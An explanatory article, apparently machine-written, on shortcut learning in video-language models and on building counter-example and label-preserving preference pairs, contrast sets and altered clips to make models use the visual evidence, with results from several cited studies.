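# Counter-example preference pairs against spurious correlations in multimodal models

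## Shortcuts in models that see, hear and read

A video-language model takes a video and a text prompt and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the clip. These models often reach the right answer without using the part of the clip that makes it right. They may name a sport from the look of the pitch, or report a bark because a dog is visible. Researchers build counter-example preference pairs to train models not to do this. Each pair contains two inputs that look alike but have different correct answers, so a model that relies on the pitch or the dog gets one of them wrong.

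### From frames to an answer

Software samples still frames from the clip, often a few dozen. A vision encoder (a neural network trained on images) turns each frame into a series of vectors. A smaller learned component, the projection, then converts these into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words. The converted frames and the words of the prompt enter the language model as one sequence. Some models have a second encoder and projection for sound. Baid, Xue and Grauman, in *Don’t Let the Video Speak*, write the output of such a model as p(y | v, a, x), the probability of a text y given the video v, the audio a and the prompt x.

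The language model produces its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. Without sound, for an answer of T tokens:

p(y | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) × p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | v, x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, a model chooses an option by comparing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D.

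Training makes the correct answers in the training data more probable, but the formula does not require the result to depend on v. If the wording of the questions already predicts those answers, a model can assign them high probabilities while hardly using the frames, and training has little left to correct.

Such a regularity is a spurious correlation. It predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer true. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel in a desert, the background predicts the label perfectly. Sorting the photographs by background is then a shortcut, a way of answering that relies on a spurious correlation instead of the evidence the question is about, which here is the animal. Nobody will notice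 the shortcut until the classifier gets a cow in a desert wrong, because test photographs from the same source have the same backgrounds and the accuracy looks excellent.

### Three shortcuts

The language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that the text alone makes likely, whatever the image or clip shows. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test clip that plays a butterfly's emergence backwards, from the butterfly beside its chrysalis to the chrysalis alone. Models must choose whether the insect is turning into a butterfly or the butterfly is turning back. Nine open models (whose weights anyone can download) chose the first option, as did Claude Opus 5 when it received a fixed set of frames. Three stronger systems that could use software tools to inspect the clip chose correctly. The wrong answer is the one that text about butterflies makes likely. A failure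 to register the order of the frames would produce the same mistake, and the two explanations are compatible, because a model that misses the order has only the prior to help it choose.

The second shortcut is to infer an event from the scene or a single frame. One question in NExT-QA, a test about everyday video clips, asks why a blade stopped moving at the end. The possible answers involve a baby, a dead battery, the man, a lady and a girl. Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 no video, only captions that another model had written for 32 separate frames. The captions describe a man in a garden with a small drone and mention no baby, lady or girl. Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the man. Knowing who was in the garden was enough, or nearly enough, to answer the question without using the moment when the blade stops.

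A third shortcut is to infer what is in one modality (a channel of input such as picture, sound or text) from what is in another. Dogs on screen usually come with barking, so when a dog is visible, a model is likely to describe the clip as "a dog barks" even if no dog barks. Baid and colleagues illustrate this with a clip in which a police car drives past while the soundtrack carries only birdsong, and the model reports a blaring siren. In another of their clips, a cat is on screen and the sound is a spoon clattering on a food tin, but the model answers yes when asked whether it heard meowing.

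Baid and colleagues also measured the effect on AVHBench, a set of yes/no questions in which the answer depends on one modality while the other may mislead. With the soundtrack held fixed, accuracy on the questions about sound was 76.8% with no frames, 76.4% with four frames and 74.0% with ten. The loss is under three points, but it is odd because extra frames should at worst be useless for a question about sound. Adding the soundtrack to ten frames, however, raised accuracy on questions about the picture from 61.5% to 77.2%. They attribute the imbalance to sight and sound occurring together in the training data, and to vision encoders having had far more data and stronger supervision than audio encoders.

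### The perplexity test

The examples so far show wrong answers, or right ones reached through shortcuts. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (February 2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues tested more directly how much an image contributes to a model's probabilities. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is for a model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 100 means that the model treats each token, on average, as one of 100 equally likely candidates.

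Wu and colleagues computed each caption's perplexity with the image it describes, with a similar image that contradicts it, and with no image. The matching image should make the caption easiest to produce and so give the lowest perplexity. For the caption "The dog is in the snow in front of some trees", the perplexity was 257.69 with no image, 519.95 with a picture of a cat and 595.02 with the picture of the dog. The averages over 1,000 random pairs from CounterCurate, a large collection of images that differ in one detail, were also lowest with no image and highest with the matching image.

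The project page for *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* identifies the model in the dog example as LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, an open model from 2024 with about seven billion parameters. The paper refers to it only as a base model, so the thousand-pair average presumably comes from the same one. The model is old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not describe current systems.

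There is also some reason to be cautious about the size of the gap. Perplexities in the hundreds are very high for a plain eleven-word sentence, which suggests that the caption's style was unfamiliar to the model in all three conditions. Adding any image might push the model towards longer and more detailed descriptions, which alone could make a terse caption less probable. But this would not explain the result of comparing the two images, because whatever effect an image has on style, the dog image should have made the sentence about the dog more probable than the cat image did.

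### Picking the preferred answer without the image

Developers often refine a model with preference pairs. Each pair is a training item made up of two alternatives, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The alternatives are usually two answers to the same question about the same image. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes an image, a question and an answer and returns a score that is higher for better answers. They can then use the score to train another model or to select the best of many candidate answers. A reward model that has learned a shortcut will therefore reward other models for using it.

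In March 2025 Li and colleagues examined how much reward models of this kind depend on the image. They started from InternVL2-8B, a model that handles images and text, and replaced the part that predicts words with a layer that outputs one score. They trained it separately on three collections of preference pairs (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested each reward model on held-out pairs from all three. They then repeated this with the images removed from training, testing or both. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher when the training and test pairs came from the same collection.

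| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both stages cost 1.2 points on average. The last row is more worrying, because there the reward model had the images throughout its training and still lost only 2.8 points when they disappeared. (Preference training of the answering model itself also works about as well with the images removed.)

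POVID shows how such a shortcut can arise. Its rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted, and the insertions often add description that the question did not ask for. A model can then pick out the rejected answer by its extra description, without the image. Length is another clue, but its direction varies between datasets. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs and in 67.8% of RLHF-V's. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy, so length cannot be the main clue.

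Clues like these do not carry over to other collections. Reward models trained and tested with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from the training collection and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. One trained on POVID fell to 47.8% in one case, slightly below chance. To test whether text shortcuts caused the drop, Li and colleagues used each text-only model to split the unfamiliar test pairs into those it got right and those it got wrong. The ordinary reward model, which also received the image, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of that difference would appear anyway if those pairs were harder, for instance because their labels are noisier.

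Their remedy gives better evidence that the shortcut harmed the reward model. They trained a text-only version alongside the reward model and gave more weight to the pairs on which the text-only version did badly. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% but lowered it by 1.2 points on familiar ones.

### Shortcuts in current video tests

Both experiments used models from 2024. The broadest evidence as of October 2026 is an audit by Song and colleagues of 115 video benchmarks (standard test sets), all in English, multiple-choice and answerable without sound. They drew 300 questions from each benchmark, or all of them if it had fewer, and tested whether models could answer with part of the input missing or scrambled, which they call shortcut attacks. They used current models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where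 the best attacking model scores within five percentage points of a reference model given 32 frames in order.

| What the attacker receives | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|
| The answer options alone | 17 |
| The question and the options | 13 |
| Other questions and answers from the tests as well | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of separate frames | 27 |
| Frames in random order, or a tenth of the clip | 15 |
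| (No attack succeeds) | 38 |

An attacker can break 35 of the 115 benchmarks without seeing any video. On VAU-Bench, where guessing would give 25%, a model scored 96.0% from the questions and options alone and 94.4% with 32 frames. On VNBench, which also has four options per question, the score rose from 26.0% without video to 73.9% with it.

Small differences between answer options can reveal the correct one. A question in ExAct, a benchmark about judging physical skills, offers five pieces of coaching advice on a basketball shot. Only the correct option says "participant" instead of "player", and only it gives no reason for the advice. Claude Opus 5 picked the correct option without seeing the question, and did the same for 240 of the 300 ExAct questions in the sample.

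Frame order matters little in many video benchmarks. On 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues could make the comparison, models given the frames in random order kept a median 96% of their ordinary accuracy. Models given only a continuous tenth of the clip kept 78%.

By this measure, the problem is growing. Among benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% break before any visual input, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write or polish many of the questions, leave patterns that other language models pick up. But a break doesn't always mean that the text leaks the answer. Some benchmarks are so hard that the reference model scores near chance, and an attacker can match that by guessing.

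The share of individual questions that a model can answer without the intended evidence is harder to estimate. Song and colleagues also screened 381,614 questions from 112 of the benchmarks and removed 76% of the distinct ones, but that figure is too high to use as an estimate. The screen dropped questions that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, answered from the text, the options or one frame, but it also dropped questions that a smaller model from the same family answered from 32 frames in the proper order, which is the intended evidence. Lucky guesses also raise the figure. If one correct answer is enough to remove a question, five independent guesses among four options would remove 76% of questions by chance. The five attempts came from two closely related models whose guesses will often coincide, so luck must account for less than that, but probably still for a considerable share. On the other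 hand, a stronger model would find shortcuts that these small models missed.

Song and colleagues built a test from the 840 hardest questions that survived the screening. Claude Opus 5, given a fixed set of frames, scored 56.8%, compared with 21.3% from the text alone. GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to search the clips, scored 79.3%, compared with 18.7% without video. The strongest systems clearly do use the video when other cues are not enough. The nine open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0%, far below the human volunteers' 55.0%, though the screening had removed the questions that models of their kind find easy.

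## What a counter-example pair is and what it is meant to teach

The two members of a counter-example pair share the features a shortcut relies on but differ in what determines the answer. For example, one clip might show a cook stirring a pan, while its counterpart shows the same cook lifting the pan at the same stove, filmed from the same angle. For both clips, the model is asked what the cook is doing with the pan. The correct answer is "stirring it" for the first clip and "lifting it" for the counterpart, and the model can't use the kitchen to choose between them because it is the same in both.

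Pairs can also differ in the order of events. *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) joins several short clips of one scene end to end, then joins the same clips in another order. Both versions contain the same footage, so a model that ignores order has almost no way to tell them apart. In other pairs, the event stays the same and one of its attributes changes. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test made of such pairs, gives the example of a girl walking in a park who gradually speeds up in one clip and slows down in the other.

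### The kitchen example and paired accuracy

If someone stirs a pan in 90 of 100 kitchen clips and lifts it in the other ten, a model that answers "stirring" whenever it detects a kitchen is right 90% of the time.

The model is then tested on 100 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair are set in the same kitchen, but one shows stirring and the other shows lifting. The model answers "stirring" all 200 times, so its accuracy on single clips drops to 50%. Its paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which it answers correctly for both clips, is 0%.

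A second model bases its answers on the cook's hands but gets one clip in ten wrong at random. It also scores 90% on the ordinary clips, so ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish it from the first model. On the pairs, it still gets 90% of single clips right, which gives a paired accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Random guessing scores lower on pairs than on single questions. A model that guesses each answer independently gets both members right in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of pairs when there are two options, and in 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% when there are four. The kitchen rule gets no pairs right, because it gives the same answer to both members and the correct answers always differ.

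Some real models show this pattern. Each *TimeBlind* item has two clips and two questions, such as whether the girl speeds up and whether she slows down. Every question has two possible answers, and the correct one flips between the clips, so a model that gets a question right for exactly one clip must have given the same answer for both. The last column below follows from the other two by that reasoning. All figures are percentages.

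| Model | Single answers correct | One question correct for both clips | Same answer for both clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Keye-VL-1.5 (8B) | 55.6 | 17.5 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 30.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 60.2 | 32.0 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 1.0 |

Keye-VL-1.5, a small open model, scored slightly better than chance on single answers and clearly worse than chance on pairs. It gave the same answer for both clips about three times in four. These repeated answers may not all come from a shortcut, because Li, Zhao and colleagues gave the models only one frame per second, and a quick movement may not appear in those frames. However, scores stayed poor with more frames.

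The main score is stricter still, because a model must answer both questions correctly for both clips. Random guessing would succeed on 1/16 of items, the same rate as for a single pair with four options. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 48.2%, and people scored 98.2%.

One member of a pair can be harder than the other. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DyBench, a test made by reversing clips, mirroring them, or joining the same segments in the opposite order. GPT-5.1 scored 76.7% on the original clips, 63.7% on all clips together and 44.9% in paired accuracy. If each pair has one original, its accuracy on the altered clips was only about 51%. A model that relies on what usually happens would be expected to show this gap, since the original clips mostly show usual events. But reversed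 motion can also look unnatural, which may make the altered clips harder for other reasons.

### Two kinds of preference from the same clips

A test needs only the two clips, the question and the two correct answers. For training, the same material yields several preference pairs.

| Type | What stays fixed | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side preference | the stirring clip and the question | "stirring" | "lifting" |
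| Answer-side preference | the lifting clip and the question | "lifting" | "stirring" |
| Video-side preference | the question and the answer "stirring" | the stirring clip | the lifting clip |
| Video-side preference | the question and the answer "lifting" | the lifting clip | the stirring clip |

An answer-side preference compares two answers to one clip, while a video-side preference compares two clips for one answer. Training on a video-side preference should make the answer more probable with the clip that makes it true than with the other clip. Developers can also train without a rejected alternative by using the question twice, once with each clip and its correct answer.

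A model that ignores the frames might assign "stirring" a probability of 0.9 and "lifting" 0.1 for every kitchen clip. It would already satisfy the first row of the table but fail the second. Training on the second row alone could make "lifting" more probable for every clip, which replaces one language prior with another. Only the two answer-side rows together force the model to use the clip, because they rank the answers to the same question in opposite orders. Ordinary preference datasets seldom contain both rows, which helps explain how the text-only reward models of Li, Wen and colleagues could do so well.

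A single video-side preference already has this effect. The blind model assigns "stirring" a probability of 0.9 with either clip, and changing the language prior can't make the two probabilities differ, because the prior is the same for both clips. Poppi and colleagues added video-side preferences to their training for this reason.

Video-side preferences are also insufficient on their own. Suppose that after training the model gives "stirring" a probability of 0.95 with the stirring clip and 0.80 with the lifting clip. The stirring clip now correctly gets the higher probability, but the model still answers "stirring" for both. The answer-side preference for the lifting clip corrects this by training the model to prefer "lifting" to "stirring" for that clip. Poppi and colleagues therefore train on both kinds of preference.

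### When the answer should stay the same

Everything described so far is meant to teach a model that its answer must change when the cause of that answer changes. In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) describe a simple case of a model failing to do this. They erased the frisbee from a photograph of dogs and asked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for the best caption. CLIP still returned a caption about two dogs sharing a frisbee.

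A model could learn this lesson too well and change its answer whenever anything in the picture changes. To prevent this, a label-preserving pair teaches the model to give the same answer to two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant to the question. If the cook stirs the pan in front of a white wall in one clip and a green wall in the other, the answer is "stirring" both times.

Whether an alteration is irrelevant depends on the question. Du and colleagues point out that the same alteration can change the answer to a question about motion but not the answer to a question about colour. For example, mirroring a clip of a red car driving left makes the car drive right but leaves it red. The two clips form a counter-example pair for a question about direction and a label-preserving pair for a question about colour.

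In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) edited images to make both label-preserving and counter-example pairs for visual question answering (VQA). They started from photographs with questions on which all ten human answers agreed, and used an image-generating network to erase objects and fill in the gaps. For label-preserving pairs, they erased something that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, such as a person when the question was about the colour of a surfboard. For counter-example pairs, they erased one of the objects to be counted in a counting question, so that the correct answer fell by one.

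They tested three models of the time. One combined image and question features directly, one used attention (a learned weighting of image regions), and one broke the question into steps. Removing an irrelevant object changed their answers in 17.9%, 7.9% and 6.5% of cases, respectively. When the ball was removed from an image of a soccer field, all three wrongly changed their answer to tennis. Sometimes an edit corrected a wrong answer. Models recognised one room as a kitchen only after a bowl was removed, apparently because they had taken the bowl as a sign of a bathroom.

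Some of these changes may have been justified, but when three people checked 4,960 of the edited images on which at least one model had changed its answer, all three agreed in 91% of cases that the original answer still held. Agarwal and colleagues also emphasize cases in which a wrong answer became right, 6.9% for the simplest model. They calculate that random disturbance would produce only 0.013%, because the models choose among 3,000 answers. That baseline is far too low, because on a yes/no question nearly any change from a wrong answer produces the right one.

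The models did much worse at counting. When one counted object was removed, they failed to lower their count by exactly one in 78% to 81% of cases. Much of this is inability to count, since they answered only 39% to 50% of the unedited counting questions correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained the models further on real images and both kinds of edit. The share of inconsistent counts fell from 77–84% to 52–60%, while accuracy on real images changed by less than half a point. Training without the label-preserving edits made the counts even more consistent but reduced accuracy somewhat. The models still failed on more than half of the edited images, even though the same process had produced the training and test edits.

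### How similar the two clips should be

Pairing a clip of a cook with a clip of a soccer match would teach a model very little, even though the clips have different correct answers. The model could rank the cook's clip higher for the answer "stirring" just by detecting the kitchen, and training would then strengthen the shortcut it was supposed to weaken.

Very similar clips carry the opposite risk. For example, two excerpts taken a second apart from one recording might have the captions "stirs the pan" and "lifts the pan", but the cook may still be stirring at the start of the second. If so, marking that clip as rejected for the answer "stirring" makes the model less likely to give a correct answer. Even when the labels are correct, the sampled frames may miss the decisive moment, and the model is then trained to treat two practically identical inputs differently.

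Shuffling the frames of a clip easily gives a second clip with the same scenery, but this method has these problems too. Poppi and colleagues object that a model can recognise shuffled clips by superficial traces, without learning anything about actions. The label is also often doubtful, because a shuffled clip of someone stirring still shows someone stirring. The most useful second clip is as similar to the first as possible while the correct answer is still plainly different.

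### Balanced images and contrast sets

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) met both limits when they built balanced image pairs for an existing collection of questions about photographs. There, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without using the image or the rest of the question, gave 87% accuracy.

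Crowd workers saw a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions. Often the object in question was so small in the original that the similar photographs didn't contain it, or the alternative was too rare, as with a banana that is not yellow. Ten other workers then answered the question for each chosen photograph. In about 9% of cases, their most common answer was the same as the original, so the two photographs did not have different answers as intended.

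Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question separately, because a model can still learn which answer goes with which wording if the answers are balanced only over the whole collection.

They also trained models on the pairs, simply as questions with different correct answers for different images. The table compares training on the original collection with training on an equally large part of the balanced one. Both columns show percentage accuracy on balanced test questions.

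| Model | Original training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.40 | 41.47 |
| Basic image model | 47.56 | 49.23 |
| Attention model | 50.31 | 51.88 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 54.22 | 56.08 |

The three models given the image gained 1.6 to 1.9 points, and the one without it gained almost nothing. The improvement therefore came from better use of the images, not from new patterns in the wording. But the improvement is small, and the same pipeline made both the test set and the training data.

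Four years later, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from pairs to small groups. Linguists had long used minimal pairs, words such as "bat" and "pat" that differ in one sound and in meaning. A contrast set gathers several slightly edited versions of one test item, usually with a different correct answer. Experts wrote the edits without consulting a model's output, so that the sets would not just collect one model's mistakes. Contrast sets therefore differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

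Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing tests. In one of them, NLVR2, a model must judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. Experts edited the test items, for instance by changing "two chow dogs" to "three" or replacing a photograph. LXMERT, a strong model at the time, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items. It got every item right, including the original, in only 30.1% of sets.

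The last figure is less damning than it looks, because a set held about three items on average, and a model with those two accuracies and independent errors would get roughly 28% of such sets completely right. The fall from 76.4% to 61.1% is better evidence that the model had learned regularities of the original test. A good score would not have ruled this out, since a contrast set covers only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues kept their sets out of training because a model trained on such edits may learn new simple rules that work only on them.

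## Building pairs from real clips

Experts can write a few hundred contrast sets by hand for a test, but training takes thousands of pairs, so most developers start from existing footage. They search it for two clips that form a pair, alter one clip to make its counterpart, or keep a single clip and write a wrong answer to pair with the right one.

### Searching for natural pairs

Researchers can build a pair by searching a large collection of captioned or labelled clips for two that resemble each other but need different answers. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) draws about 55,000 multiple-choice questions from nine existing collections. Each question is paired with another that has the same wording and a similar clip but the opposite answer.

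Much of the resemblance between paired clips comes from the source videos. Nearly half of the questions in Minimal Video Pairs use recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks around a table, where the table and the camera hardly change from one recording to the next. About a fifth come from tests of intuitive physics, which researchers often build in matched sets. In IntPhys2, a newer test of this type, each scene consists of two physically possible clips and two impossible ones, according to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). Many physics clips are computer renderings, so a collection that includes them is only loosely "real footage". Only about 5% of the questions in Minimal Video Pairs fall under temporal reasoning. Natural pairs are plentiful mainly where somebody has recorded the same set-up many times.

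The labels seem good. People scored 92.9% on the pairs, so there can't be many whose answers a careful viewer would dispute. The best open model of the time scored 40.2%.

For ordinary footage, a developer needs a way to measure the resemblance between clips. Li, Im and Fazli (2024) built *VidHalluc*, a test for hallucinations, which are answers that describe something the clip does not show. They searched three captioned collections: ActivityNet (everyday activities), YouCook2 (cooking) and VALOR32K. They cut the ActivityNet and YouCook2 videos into segments by action and compared every pair of segments within each video. In VALOR32K, they paired clips at random.

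They gave every pair of clips two similarity scores. One came from CLIP or SigLIP, encoders that were trained on captioned images and respond mainly to what a scene is about. The other came from DINOv2, an encoder that was trained on images alone and responds more to visual detail. For each score, they averaged the encoder's output over each clip and compared the two averages. They kept pairs that scored above 0.9 on CLIP or SigLIP and below 0.6 on DINOv2.

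Several rounds of checking followed:

- Software discarded pairs in which either clip lasted less than a second.
- GPT-4 used the existing captions to list the actions and scenes in each clip, and pairs with identical actions dropped out.
- Four people removed pairs in which a clip had no clear action or more than one, or in which both clips showed the same action.
- Software generated the questions, and nine people compared them with the clips.

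The result was 5,002 clips and 9,295 questions. The nine reviewers changed 1,045 of the questions, about 11%, although four people had already checked the pairs. A developer who mines training pairs and skips this last check should expect an error rate at least that high.

The two thresholds also favour clips that are about much the same thing but look different in detail, since their DINOv2 score must be low. One of the test's examples comes from a cleaning video in which someone cleans the sinks and also puts down a bottle of blue liquid. A model might tell such clips apart by the camera angle or an object in the background, which it could not do with clips of a cook stirring and then lifting the same pan. Most of the open models that Li and colleagues tested use an encoder of the CLIP family, so requiring a high CLIP score selected clips that those encoders barely distinguish. These models'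 scores therefore reflect their worst cases better than their usual performance.

Developers can also search for clips by caption, which lets them ask for a particular action. *Verbs in Action* (Momeni, 2023) trained a model to match clips with text while paying more attention to verbs. It changed the verbs in captions to make them false, then used a CLIP-based search to look through a large video collection for a clip that each false caption did describe. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of verbs, on Kinetics-400 (naming the action in a clip) and on finding the right caption in Spoken Moments in Time, the source of the original training clips.

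| Training data | Clip–text pairs | Verb test | Kinetics-400 | Spoken Moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 481,000 | 69.9 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| With false captions | 481,000 | 78.0 | 55.8 | 78.6 |
| With false captions and retrieved clips | 1,220,000 | 78.7 | 51.8 | 75.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the false captions. Adding the retrieved clips raised the verb score by 0.7 points but lowered scores on the other two tests by about four. Momeni attributes the drop to noise, since many retrieved clips presumably did not show what the caption described. That is plausible, but the retrieved clips also outnumbered the original ones, and a model trained mostly on other footage would probably do worse on Spoken Moments even with perfect captions.

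A developer can also edit the pairs that a search returns. *TwinPast* (2026) tests whether models that watch a video as it arrives can remember what happened earlier. Its 350 pairs were built from ten existing collections, including Minimal Video Pairs and DyBench. Both clips in a pair end with the same added footage, which lasts at least five seconds and averages 37. A model that receives only the last four seconds therefore gets identical input for both clips and has no basis for answering differently. A person inspected every pair, question and answer, which may be one reason there are only 350 pairs.

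### Altering a clip

A developer can create a pair by altering a clip instead of finding a match for it. The process starts with an ordinary training example, which consists of a clip, a question and a correct answer. Software changes the clip, and training treats the original as preferred and the changed version as rejected for the same answer. This creates a preference between the two videos without any new labels.

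In *PaMi-VDPO* (April 2025), Ding, Zhang and colleagues compared seven ways of making the rejected clip. They trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from two existing collections. They used a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the model's relative probability of the preferred alternative, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The list below gives six of the alterations, each with a type of question whose correct answer it would change. The seventh combined two of the others.

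| Alteration | What the software does | The answer changes if the question is about |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | crops less than 20% of the frame | something in the lost part |
| Shuffle | puts the frames in random order | the order of events |
| Reverse | plays the clip backwards | order or direction |
| Frame rate | samples the frames at a different rate | speed |
| Same video | takes another excerpt from the same recording | something that differs between the excerpts |
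| Different video | takes a clip from an unrelated video | almost anything |

VideoHallucer, a set of yes/no questions, measured hallucination, and the average of NExT-QA, TempCompass and Video-MME measured general ability. Using another excerpt from the same video as the rejected clip raised the VideoHallucer score by 3.5 points but lowered the general score by 1.1. Reversing the clip raised the VideoHallucer score by only 1.0. Rejected clips that no longer resembled the original improved neither score much. The training loss fell quickly with these clips, a sign that they were too easy to tell from the originals.

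The other excerpt probably works best because it is the only similar-looking alternative in which something different may happen. The two excerpts form a natural pair that can be found without a search. But nobody has checked whether they differ in any relevant way, and the loss in general ability suggests that they often don't.

### False rejection

A false rejection is a clip marked as rejected although the answer is still true of it. Ding and colleagues illustrate it with a reversed clip. Reversing a clip changes the answer to a question about the order of events, so training can properly reject the clip. It doesn't change where the objects are, so rejecting the clip for a question about their location would be a false rejection. The effect of the alteration depends on the question, as it does with Du and colleagues' mirrored clip of a red car.

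A model can fit a false rejection only by responding to a difference unrelated to the answer, such as a trace of the alteration, or by becoming less likely to give that answer in general. This may affect its answers well beyond the altered clips.

To test whether false rejections caused the harm, they used GPT-4o to pick out 3,000 training examples with questions about time, such as direction, speed or sequence. Shuffling the frames should make the answers to most of these questions false. They trained one model on this "clean" set and another on a "mixed" set of 3,000 examples drawn at random, using shuffled clips as the rejected alternatives in both. The model trained on the clean set hallucinated less and kept its general ability, while the one trained on the mixed set lost general ability and had a less stable training loss.

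This supports their explanation, but the two sets differ in more than the share of false rejections. The clean set contains only questions about time, and TempCompass, one of the three general tests, is also about time, so some of the benefit may come from training on more such questions. A fairer control would train on the clean questions but alter the clips in a way that keeps the answers true, such as cropping them slightly.

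### Weighting several altered clips

Using GPT-4o or human reviewers to choose a suitable alteration for every question would be expensive, so Ding and colleagues make several altered versions of each clip and weight each one using the model's own output.

The model receives the question x with the original clip v and then with each altered clip vᵢ. For each altered clip, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence dᵢ between the model's output probabilities p for the original and pᵢ for the altered version. This is a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. The weight αᵢ of each altered clip grows with its divergence:

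dᵢ = JS(p, pᵢ)

αᵢ = exp(dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ)

The weights add up to one. Let R(y | v, x) stand for the logarithm of the probability of the answer y under the model in training, minus the same logarithm under the frozen copy. Training then increases the difference

R(y | v, x) − Σᵢ αᵢ R(y | vᵢ, x)

An altered clip that barely changes the output is probably a false rejection and should count for less. For example, if the question is about where the objects are, reversing the clip should barely change the output, while an excerpt in which someone has moved the objects should change it.

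The standard version uses two altered clips, one shuffled and one taken from elsewhere in the same video (or a crop if there is no other excerpt). The table compares it with other ways of training on the same 10,000 examples. VideoHallucer pairs basic questions, which should be answered yes, with questions containing an invented detail, which should be answered no. Its overall score counts a pair only if the model answers both questions correctly. EventHallusion is another hallucination test.

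| Training | Basic | Invented detail | VideoHallucer overall | EventHallusion | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| Correct answers only | 85.1 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| Answer-side preferences | 81.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| One altered clip | 75.5 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Two altered clips, weighted | 82.8 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

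With one altered clip, the model gained 7.1 points on questions with an invented detail but lost 8.6 on basic ones. It had largely just become more likely to answer no, as one would expect if false rejections were training it against correct answers. The weighted version kept the gain and nearly all of the score on basic questions. The fairest baseline is training on correct answers alone, because it uses the same examples. The weighted version beat it by 3.7 points on VideoHallucer overall, 4.8 on EventHallusion and 0.2 on the general tests. On another model, LongVA, it beat answer-side preferences by 2.8 points on VideoHallucer overall.

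Unless the divergence is summed over many tokens, the formula can only slightly reduce the weight of false rejections. With natural logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If one altered clip changes the output completely and the other not at all, their weights are in the ratio exp(0.69) to exp(0), or two to one, so the useless clip still receives a third of the total weight.

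The experiments fit this. On VideoHallucer, the gain was 2.6 points with a single altered clip, 4.6 with two weighted equally, and 5.3 with two weighted by the formula. Most of the improvement over a single altered clip therefore came from adding a second, different alteration. Weighting mattered more for general ability, which rose by 0.4 points with equal weights and 1.2 with the formula. When Ding and colleagues reversed the rule, favouring the altered clip that changed the output least, general ability fell by 0.7 points. Using three or four altered clips instead of two made almost no difference.

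The method also fails where counter-example pairs are most needed. If a model answers from the language prior, its output hardly changes with the clip, so all the divergences are close to zero and the weights come out equal. The weights can't separate true rejections from false ones until the model makes some use of the frames. Even then, a large shift doesn't guarantee a true rejection, since shuffled frames may disrupt a model's output without making the answer false.

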